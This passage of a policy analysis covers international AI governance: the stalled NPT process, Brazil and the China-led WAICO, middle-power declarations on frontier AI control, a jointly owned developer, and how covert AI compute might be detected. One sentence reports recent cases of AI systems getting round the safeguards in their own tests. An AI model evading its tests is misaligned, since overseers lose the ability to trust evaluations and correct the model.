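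The immediate cause was a disagreement over a paragraph about Iran's breaches of the treaty, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Việt then asked the parties to at least adopt a procedural decision on improving the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Việt calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime."

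The critics of the nuclear powers would have gained little even if the 2026 Nonproliferation Treaty conference had reached consensus, because the draft mostly reaffirmed what the parties had already agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010 (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). Clashes over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 likewise hid wide disappointment with weak drafts, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

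### The ban treaty of 2017

Review conferences work by consensus, so one nuclear power can stop any new commitment. Brazil, South Africa, Mexico, Nigeria, Austria and Ireland avoided this by taking the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2016 they sponsored a resolution to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

| Date | Decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
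| June 1968 | General Assembly endorses the NPT | 95 | 4 |
| August 2016 | UN working group recommends talks on a ban | 68 | 22 |
| December 2016 | General Assembly orders the talks | 113 | 35 |
| July 2017 | Conference adopts the ban treaty | 122 | 1 |

The last vote looks overwhelming because the nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. The Netherlands, an American ally, attended and cast the only vote against. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Brazil was the first country to sign, in September 2017, and had still not ratified it seven years later. Signing a treaty is an easy way to protest, and even its leading supporters may not feel much urgency about ratifying it.

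Half a century of argument made it harder for the nuclear powers to say that they meant to keep their weapons forever, but did much less to reduce their arsenals. Duarte concedes that the parties have never held the disarmament negotiations that Article VI requires, and the largest cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow. Brazil's gains for itself were more concrete. It kept its enrichment plant and avoided the stricter inspections, mainly because it already had working centrifuges and a regional agency to inspect them. A country that wanted similar exceptions from an AI compact would need its own data centres and inspectors as well as good arguments.

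### The same grievance about AI

Brazil's government now says much the same about AI as Araújo Castro said about the atom. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has argued that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries, according to Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026). Brazil has also said at international meetings that it should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western.

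South Africa and Indonesia have similar priorities. South Africa promoted an AI programme for Africa as chair of the G20 in 2025, but the United States boycotted its summit in Johannesburg. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025. In a statement from Rio de Janeiro that July, the BRICS leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology.

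These governments can object in several forums, but none has much power over the United States or China. The UN Global Dialogue lets every member state speak but cannot make binding rules. Its mandate also excludes military AI, one of the few subjects on which Trump and Xi have claimed to agree. The Security Council can bind all member states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

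BRICS is a useful forum for criticising Washington, but it works by consensus and China is a member, so it could do almost nothing against a compact that Beijing had helped write. The critics would have to go back to the General Assembly, as they did in 2016, and settle for a resolution that neither power had to obey.

### Who joined WAICO, and why

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among WAICO's first signatories, and names Brazil, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the others. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Neither report names the African signatories, and South Africa's membership remains unconfirmed. None of the named countries controls a chokepoint in making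 advanced chips.

Brazil's government gives practical reasons for joining WAICO. It says the organisation will match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, train people and support joint research, including open-source projects (TeleSíntese, *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO*, 2026). Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls membership a hedge between the US and China. Brazil had new reason to hedge after Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025, partly to protest against the trial of Jair Bolsonaro, Lula's predecessor.

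Members mainly expect models they can adapt to their own languages and run on their own servers, where no foreign government can switch them off. China has encouraged this expectation, most recently with Xi's offer of an open-source community for BRICS. In late summer he also promised an AI cooperation centre and 100 projects for members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, according to Brasil de Fato's *China anuncia centro de IA e 100 projetos de cooperação com países* (2026).

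A free model still needs computers to run on. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a Brazilian sociologist, told Xinhua that Brazil should work more closely with China but lacks the computing infrastructure that its universities and government need. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had reason to choose enthusiastic experts, so his reservation deserves some weight. Most of the chips that would fill the gap are American designs, so WAICO is a much better hedge for models than for hardware.

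Membership has required very little of members so far. China was the first member to approve the founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Its legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026)). Brazil has signed but still has to complete its own procedures, so it could delay or drop out without breaking any obligation.

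### If China helped write the rules

If China agreed with the United States to stop or restrict open-weight releases, WAICO members' supply of new models would depend on the two governments they were trying to hedge between. According to Xinhua, the founding agreement commits members to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and Beijing could cite the commitment to safety to defend a restriction.

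China would probably offer these countries something to keep their support. It could let them use its newer models on Chinese servers, keep releasing weaker ones openly, and pay for training and small data centres. WAICO would be the obvious channel. It might then become more important to its members just as they lost the freedom to turn to other suppliers, much as access to reactors became a reward for complying with the NPT.

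Most members would take the offer. Laos and Cuba, for example, could not build a frontier model anyway and could not easily withstand a quarrel with Beijing. Brazil, Indonesia and perhaps South Africa would find it harder to accept quietly, because they have large markets, research universities and a long record of objecting to this kind of arrangement.

Brazil might soften its criticism considerably if the United States and China gave it a seat on the compact's council, or promised it one. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2015 that Brazil asks for more democratic international institutions but, if it cannot get them, wants to be among the power brokers. The two powers could not offer seats to every country of Brazil's size, but they could try to split the group by offering one to Brazil or Indonesia.

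A regional inspectorate like ABACC would also make the rules more acceptable, since few Brazilian officials would want American and Chinese inspectors in their data centres. Argentina would be the natural partner again, but it has joined Pax Silica while Brazil has joined WAICO. In 1991 both countries were outside the NPT and under the same pressure, which made cooperation much easier.

### What Brazil and its partners would do under each form of compact

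Under a consultative compact, these countries would welcome the talks and ask the two powers to report to the UN, but otherwise carry on as before. They would also welcome a mutual compact, because since the 1960s they have asked the strongest states to restrain themselves first. Their enthusiasm would fade if Chinese open-weight models stopped improving, and they would then ask for chips or training as compensation.

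A general compact that also bound the United States and China would divide Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Brazil has perhaps a 45% chance of signing within two years and a 75% chance within five. It waited thirty years to join the NPT, but it would probably move faster this time because a country that stayed out of a strict AI agreement could lose its chip supply almost at once. Indonesia would be somewhat quicker, with about a 60% chance of signing within two years, because it signed the NPT in 1970 and has generally preferred to contest agreements as a member. South Africa would probably fall between the two. All three would ask for an expiry date, and they would be wise to insist on one, because critics of the NPT had little leverage left after its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

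If the two powers kept building frontier models and barred everyone else from doing so, Brazil would most likely refuse to sign the agreement and lead a campaign against it at the UN. Brazil would have about a 20% chance of signing within two years, and Indonesia about 40%. The General Assembly would very probably pass a resolution calling for wider access and equal limits in the future, since China could vote for that. A resolution condemning the agreement is much less likely, at perhaps one in four, because many governments depend on Chinese loans, American security or both. The Assembly has also backed an unequal treaty before. In 1968 it endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by a huge majority when both superpowers wanted it.

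The critics could make the compact less legitimate, and they might get a review conference and some money for training, but they are unlikely to make either power stop building AI. These estimates assume that Brazil roughly keeps Lula's foreign policy. A president closer to Trump might sign whatever Washington proposed and leave WAICO's founding agreement unratified in Congress.

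## Canada, France and Britain: building a coalition of middle powers

Brazil and its partners had votes at the UN but little that the great powers needed. Canada, France and Britain are trying to form a smaller, richer group that would test AI models to common standards and might eventually build its own model. In the autumn of 2026, governments involved in this effort issued two joint texts, and Britain proposed a third. All three texts call for tighter control of frontier AI, so their supporters would find it awkward to oppose a US–China agreement that provided it.

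### Carney's speech and Canada's budget

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known case for such a coalition at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He argued that the old international order had broken down for good, and that a country negotiating alone with a much stronger one does so from weakness. Middle powers had to act together, he said, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He wanted different coalitions for different problems instead of one large alliance. On AI, he said like-minded democracies should cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest data centres). Carney had agreed a new partnership with China days earlier, so the speech also defended hedging.

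Canada has spent much less than the speech might suggest. Carney's first budget, two months before Davos, gave public AI computing about C$926 million (roughly US$660 million) over five years, most of it money the government had already set aside. Brookings expects five American companies to spend a combined US$700 billion in 2026, which is about US$660 million every eight hours.

Canada has been more willing to sign agreements. It launched a technology alliance with Germany in February and held a summit with the EU in the autumn. When the United States asked the G20 in September to create no new institutions for governing AI, Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*).

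### From the September call to the Paris declaration

On 21 September, two days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It begins with recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards in their own tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, and that they wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body.

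Seven weeks later President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and some of them signed a declaration that cites the September call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The next day the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and dropped one company, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation.

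*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Germany, India and South Korea are also missing from the Dutch list. The group includes the Netherlands and Japan, two of the four places that advanced chip production depends on, but the declaration does not cover chips.

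The signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Testing.** They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build in ways to shut a model down.
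- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or limits on what anyone may build. According to Stanciuc, the French group CeSIA said it lacks teeth, and the wording supports that complaint. Developers promise shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control", which excludes every copy of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The parties agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents "would help". Having companies as signatories probably made the text weaker than the September call, since OpenAI was unlikely to agree to mandatory testing by a new international body.

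The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the things that need quick results, but the published Canadian version leaves it out. The Canadian copy may just be an earlier draft. Verification is the part of the declaration that would matter most to a US–China compact, because Washington and Beijing will not take each other's word.

### The Manchester Compact

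Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, citing "national interest", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. In November 2026 it signed Macron's new text within a day. By then it had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and AI looked more dangerous.

Burnham wants to go further when Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit in December. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, a set of principles for the whole G20. Burnham wants members to agree that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and that the technology should be kept from bad actors. Leaders would meet in Manchester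 on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of Burnham explaining the plan to a parliamentary committee. Burnham said that the independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. He read out a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute wrote that AI might improve faster than people's ability to control it, but that this was highly uncertain. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months together.

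| | Call for Control, September | Paris declaration, November | Manchester Compact, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 21, and the European Commission | 6, then 9 | the G20 |
| Outside testing | mandatory | "where appropriate" | independent experts, perhaps inside laboratories |
| New institution | possibly an oversight body | none, but may explore a "cooperation mechanism" | none so far |

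The G20 is a better forum than Paris in that its members include both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. But it works by consensus and cannot compel anyone, and the United States urged it throughout the autumn not to build anything. Burnham seems to have noticed the problem, since he told the committee that he wanted a conversation about "global guardrails" and credited the word to Trump.

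According to a Politico analysis summarised in the Greek site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. Brown's London summit created the Financial Stability Board. (Stan reports that the board's chair warned G20 finance ministers this September that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.) But banks had already failed before the summit, and Washington wanted a deal. To create a new institution, Burnham will need either a comparable disaster or a change of mind in the White House.

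Britain also has no AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces one, despite pressure from parliament. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker in September. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Britain could probably organise the middle powers, but brokering between Washington and Beijing is harder because it is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

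### A jointly owned frontier developer

Testing other countries' models leaves a coalition dependent on them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. Its 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several researchers from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, one of whom led the drafting. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) published the plan that November.

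Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without its own frontier AI must either buy from the US and China and depend on them, or limit its use of AI and grow weaker. National companies acting alone duplicate one another's costs. Open-weight models are cheap, but governments may block their release once the models become dangerous enough. A partnership could share the cost of training a model, which doesn't depend on how many people use it, and each country would pay to run the model for its own users.

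A coalition of middle powers would start with little computing power. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, and China had the equivalent of 231,000. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about a fourteenth of the American total. The blueprint forecast that five European gigafactories would add more than 500,000 chips by 2027, but the EU opened its tender only in July 2026, so few if any will be running by then.

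Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. This is less encouraging for a middle-power coalition than it sounds, because the figure would count a French-born researcher who has spent twenty years in California, and because citation counts reflect old papers as much as current skill. Some of these people would go home for a serious project, but the figure doesn't show how many.

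The cost projections start from estimates for 2025. They multiply the cost of the leading training run by 2.4 each year and that of the leading computing cluster by 1.9.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford these sums. But each figure covers a single run or cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year. The training costs also leave out salaries, and the projections could be far too low. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the blueprint's figure for that year.

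The main objection is that American companies spend far more. The blueprint projected that they would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Brookings estimates that five of them will spend about $700 billion in 2026. The 2028 cluster would cost about 3% of the Brookings figure. A partnership that spent even a tenth as much as those five companies would need $70 billion a year, more than forty times the budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory that the blueprint cites as a precedent.

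The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of the American money pays for serving customers. The blueprint also cites DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that got fairly close to the frontier with less money. A partnership could probably train one good model, but keeping up with the next three generations would be much harder, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that this would take significantly more investment.

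They also leave the founding governments to settle who joins, how much each pays, where the main sites go and who may use the models. The members might license their models, run them centrally or release them openly. The most serious gap is in hardware. According to a note at the end, the plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. Washington could therefore stop the project by refusing export licences.

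### Build or adopt?

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. Ball has worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, which would certainly prefer foreign customers to foreign rivals, but the argument is strong on its merits. A hospital system that uses a rented model well gains more than one that waits for a national model and uses it badly. Adoption also costs much less than a frontier laboratory, and most of the work remains useful if a country later changes supplier.

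Nuclear history supports arguments both for and against the proposed AI partnership. British and Canadian scientists worked on the American wartime bomb project, but in 1946 Congress cut off cooperation with both countries. Britain then built its own atomic bomb, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and regained American nuclear cooperation in 1958. Canada never built a bomb but still developed a successful reactor industry. Britain's experience suggests that the surest way to regain access is to show that one can manage without it. But the partnership would need American permission to get its chips, which Britain did not need to get its uranium.

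The June cut-off showed the weakness of relying on adoption alone, since nobody can adapt a model that has been switched off. If a compact stopped the United States and China from developing more advanced models too, cheap models would catch up, which would largely settle the argument in Leicht and Ball's favour. A compact that barred only everyone else would give middle powers much more reason to want their own developer, but would also forbid them from having one.

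### What breaks coalitions and what has held some together

Free riding is an old problem for coalitions, and it would affect this one because a country that pays nothing can still read published test results and download an open model. This hardly matters for testing, which is cheap enough for Britain to do much of it alone. It matters a lot for a $20 billion cluster, because every finance minister would prefer that another country paid for it.

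Rival companies make a joint effort harder. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and Japan and South Korea have their own projects. Each government would want its own company to lead, or at least to get the main contract. Companies can cooperate when the terms suit them. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported on 3 December that eight had agreed to work together to "win the AI race". But large public projects tend to divide the work according to who paid. ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, lets its members contribute components instead of cash. It was originally due to start operating in 2016, and research is now scheduled to begin in 2034, an 18-year delay that AI developers could not accept. The blueprint also proposes contributions in kind.

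American pressure works on countries one at a time. The State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" would give a member of Pax Silica a reason to stay out of a joint developer. Washington and its companies can also attract allies by offering them seats in a US-led coalition. Five days after the June order, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for such a coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Most American allies would probably choose the coalition over a joint developer if they could join only one.

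Some joint projects have lasted. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income, share one main site and do research that no company could sell directly. Airbus had a product to sell and gave every partner factory work, though it took about thirty years to overtake Boeing.

The most useful precedent is Urenco. On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT took effect, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to enrich uranium together, and their company became one of the world's largest suppliers of reactor fuel services. The three middle powers got a very sensitive technology without breaking the new rules because they accepted inspections and gave one another a say over exports. However, A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. A joint AI developer might be able to operate under a US–China compact in a similar form if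 it stayed below the compact's limits, let inspectors in, and protected its models better than Urenco's partners protected their designs.

### Opponent, member or inspector?

The coalition's own texts make outright opposition to a US–China agreement unlikely. A government that asked for mandatory testing in September would find it hard to object to an agreement that required it. But it could object to being left out of decisions about the tests, and would presumably ask for a say.

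Middle powers have offered to check on superpowers before. In August 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to monitor a halt in American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union welcomed the idea, but the United States did not want a halt and declined. A quieter effort that began in 1976 had more success. A group of scientific experts in Geneva, set up on Sweden's initiative, developed and tested a shared network for detecting underground explosions. When governments negotiated the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, they based much of its monitoring system on that work.

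The AI Security Institute and the Paris testing framework could become the equivalent for AI. If Washington and Beijing ever wanted to check each other's models, they would need agreed tests, and having some already written would save time. The coalition is less prepared for physical inspections. Evaluators study how models behave, and none of the three texts creates an inspectorate to visit data centres and count chips.

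Access would be a difficulty for both. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. If evaluators from a friendly country cannot publish everything about an American company, they should expect to publish much less about a Chinese one. Beijing would also consider which governments the evaluators came from. Seven of the nine in the Paris group are treaty allies of the United States, and the other two are Bahrain, which hosts an American fleet, and Sierra Leone. China would be more likely to accept evaluators from a group that also included Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore.

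### What the coalition would do under each form of compact

Under a consultative compact, the coalition would ask for briefings and propose its own scheme for classifying incidents, which the two powers have not yet defined. The Manchester summit would be its main opportunity. There is perhaps a 60% chance that G20 leaders at the summit endorse some version of human control over AI, because Chinese and American officials have both made similar statements. The chance that they create a new institution is about 10%, and it would stay low unless Washington changed its position.

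An agreement by the United States and China to limit their own AI development would divide the group. Britain would probably offer to match the limits, while Canada would be tempted to compete with France for American researchers. Governments would be most receptive to the blueprint for a joint developer in this case, but the chance that at least three of them commit $5 billion or more to it within two years is only about 15%. That chance depends on Washington continuing to license the chips the developer would need.

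If a general compact also bound the United States and China, Britain and Canada would each probably sign within two years (about 75%), since both have close ties to Washington and neither controls a company at the frontier. Five or more middle powers are unlikely to organise a joint refusal (below 10%). The coalition would ask for seats on the council and jobs for its evaluators. It would have about a 60% chance of getting third-country experts involved in designing tests, but only about a 25% chance of getting them into American and Chinese data centres.

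If the two powers kept developing AI and barred everyone else from doing so, the coalition would probably split. Britain would seek guaranteed access to the models and an exemption for the work of Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory that has its headquarters in London but an American owner. If it got both, it would have about an even chance of signing the agreement within two years. Canada would be slightly less likely to sign, at about 40%. France would probably refuse, but the chance that all three refuse for a year is no more than 15%.

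These estimates assume that Carney and Burnham stay in office. Macron's term ends in May 2027, six months before the Manchester summit, and the next French president may have little interest in a coalition that Macron started.

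## Secret programmes, nuclear and AI

Canada, France and Britain are building their coalition in public, but a government that wanted frontier AI badly enough could build it in secret, whether or not it had signed a compact. Ten states have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret, and only South Africa finished a bomb that way. Israel and Pakistan also got the bomb, but mainly because the United States chose not to stop them. A secret AI project would face some of the same obstacles, but it would get easier with time.

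### Four ways to seek the bomb

Most research on the spread of nuclear weapons is about why states want them. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studied how states go about getting them in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). He sorts their behaviour into four strategies:

- Hedging: a state assembles some of the technology and skills but puts off the decision to build.
- Sprinting: a state builds as fast as it can because nobody is able to stop it.
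- Sheltered pursuit: a state builds while a great power tolerates the programme for its own reasons and protects it from others.
- Hiding: a state builds in secret and hopes to finish before anyone finds out.

Narang identifies 29 states that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons. Several appear more than once in his list of cases because they changed strategy over time.

| Strategy | States that used it | States that got the bomb this way |
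|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 22 | none, by definition |
| Sprinting | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | 4 | 3 |
| Hiding | 10 | 1 |

China accounts for the gap in the third row because it began its programme under Soviet protection and finished it on its own. Narang says that 19 states actively tried to build a bomb (his list names only 18) and that ten succeeded.

His theory predicts a state's choice from the answers to a series of questions. A state that faces no serious military threat will develop nuclear technology and go no further. A threatened state with a nuclear-armed ally will hedge in case the ally leaves. A threatened state without such an ally will hedge until its leaders agree that they want the bomb. It will then sprint if it is strong enough, look for shelter if a great power needs its help, and otherwise hide.

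The theory correctly predicts 40 of 46 choices by Narang's count, though he classified the cases himself. One of the misses is France, which had an American guarantee through NATO but did not trust it. In a review of the book, Switzer (2024) argues that a signed pact matters less than whether a government trusts its protector to honour it, and that the theory is more a rule of thumb than a testable model. That seems right, and the same caution applies to using the theory for AI.

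### Israel and Pakistan under American tolerance

France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s. President Kennedy pressed Israel hard to admit American inspectors, but no president cut off support. Narang attributes this to Israel's value as an American foothold in the Middle East and to its friends in Congress and the White House, who opposed making arms sales depend on nuclear restraint. Washington went along with Israel's pretence that it had no weapons programme. By 1967 Israel could build a bomb, though it has never admitted to having nuclear weapons.

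Pakistan started its nuclear programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and at first had to hide it. In 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for sending arms and money to the Afghan resistance. American officials then shielded the programme from Congress, in some cases by lying.

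With that protection, Pakistan could take more risks in buying components abroad. It already had centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan, and China helped too. Narang dates its first usable weapon to 1987. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan had the weapon. Narang thinks sanctions might have stopped the programme if the Soviet Union had stayed out of Afghanistan, though he allows that Pakistan might have succeeded anyway, more slowly and at greater cost.

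In both cases Washington sincerely opposed the spread of nuclear weapons but gave another goal priority. China later made a similar choice about North Korea, preferring a nuclear-armed neighbour to one that might collapse and send millions of refugees across the border.

### South Africa hides, builds and disarms

South Africa had no protector willing to tolerate a bomb, but it had its own uranium and built an enrichment plant near Pretoria. The programme was never completely secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and both, along with France, pressed South Africa to call off the planned test. The programme continued without a test, and South Africa had its first device by 1979.

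Narang, who called South Africa "every hider's inspiration," told MIT News that American intelligence had poor coverage of the Southern Hemisphere and that the country was good at hiding what its enrichment plant could do. Outsiders suspected a weapons programme but knew little about how far it had got.

By 1989 South Africa had six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk then ended the programme as the Cold War and the fighting in Angola wound down, and the government took the weapons apart. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 but did not admit to having had the bombs until 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium that South Africa had declared. This gave other governments fairly good reason to believe that it had not kept back enough uranium for a bomb.

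### What helped and what gave programmes away

Apart from being a great power, having a protector is the best predictor of whether a state in Narang's cases got the bomb. Every state that kept its protection succeeded, while South Korea and Taiwan failed because their protector itself objected. However, the sample is tiny, and it is easier to recognise protection afterwards than in advance.

Foreign suppliers saved Israel and Pakistan years of work, but they could not protect a programme that others were determined to stop. Syria built a copy of a North Korean reactor with North Korean help, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007, probably weeks before the Syrians would have loaded the fuel.

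Hiding a programme also takes time, which Narang calls "the world's best weapon against hiders." A government that wants to keep a programme small and quiet has to divide it into separate parts, which slows the work and gives other countries longer to find it.

The programmes that came to light were often exposed by people or documents. Analysts had seen the Syrian building in satellite images for years without worrying about it, until Israeli intelligence copied files from a Syrian official's laptop. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two more cases. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, which were banned under a treaty that had no inspectors.

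### What outsiders could see of an AI project

A hidden AI project would need chips, electricity, skilled people and, preferably, an existing model to start from. Outsiders can observe chips well, electricity and skilled people partly, and models hardly at all.

Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could track each new chip from the factory to its first owner. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that customs data would help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so the records of companies that supply data centres would also help.

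Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but could identify the sites of only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The true limit is surely much lower, since those chips are probably spread among many ordinary owners.

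Large clusters are also conspicuous because they use so much power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Epoch AI recognises such sites in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tried to hide them. Below that size, an AI data centre is much harder to tell from other buildings. They cannot rule out that sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips could be deliberately concealed, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. The 10,000-chip threshold rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

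A thousand chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in 12 days, so a serious violation could be much too small for satellites to detect reliably. Such a run would still be far from the frontier. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing a project that large.

If an agreement tracked all new chips, hidden stocks could not grow much after it began, so inspectors would mainly have to find chips that already existed. Chips that governments bought beforehand would therefore matter a great deal. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and years of public negotiation between Washington and Beijing would give them plenty of notice.

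Researchers are harder to count than chips, but they may disclose a secret programme. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, so other researchers might notice if a government hired several dozen of the best. If the nuclear cases are a guide, interviews and protection for whistleblowers would probably reveal more than another satellite. They would reveal less if AI systems could do most of the research.

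Outsiders can see very little of the last ingredient. Barnett notes that the trained parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Nobody keeps a reliable list of who has a copy.

### Why AI is harder to account for than uranium

A country has to produce every kilogram of enriched uranium, which leaves records, waste and worn machinery for inspectors to examine. South Africa could show that it had disarmed because inspectors could account for its uranium. A model's parameters can be copied to many places within a day, so a government that trained a forbidden model and later deleted every copy could still be unable to prove that none remained. Barnett considers this kind of proof perhaps infeasible, and argues that governments should prevent the training because they may not be able to undo it.

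Barnett points out that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few. A covert programme might therefore avoid the expense of training by stealing a finished model. Nuclear spies stole bomb designs, but their governments still had to produce the fissile material.

The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, so inspectors have to watch what they are doing. Governments would be reluctant to allow that in military data centres, so a state that was complying could look guilty because it was protecting ordinary military secrets.

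### How a fixed training limit loses force

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, cites an estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the need for compute, drawn from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If C is the compute needed at the start and h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months is

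C × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose that a compact bans training above 10^24 FLOP and that a dangerous model takes 10^25, ten times the limit. The model comes within the limit when the required compute has fallen tenfold, which takes

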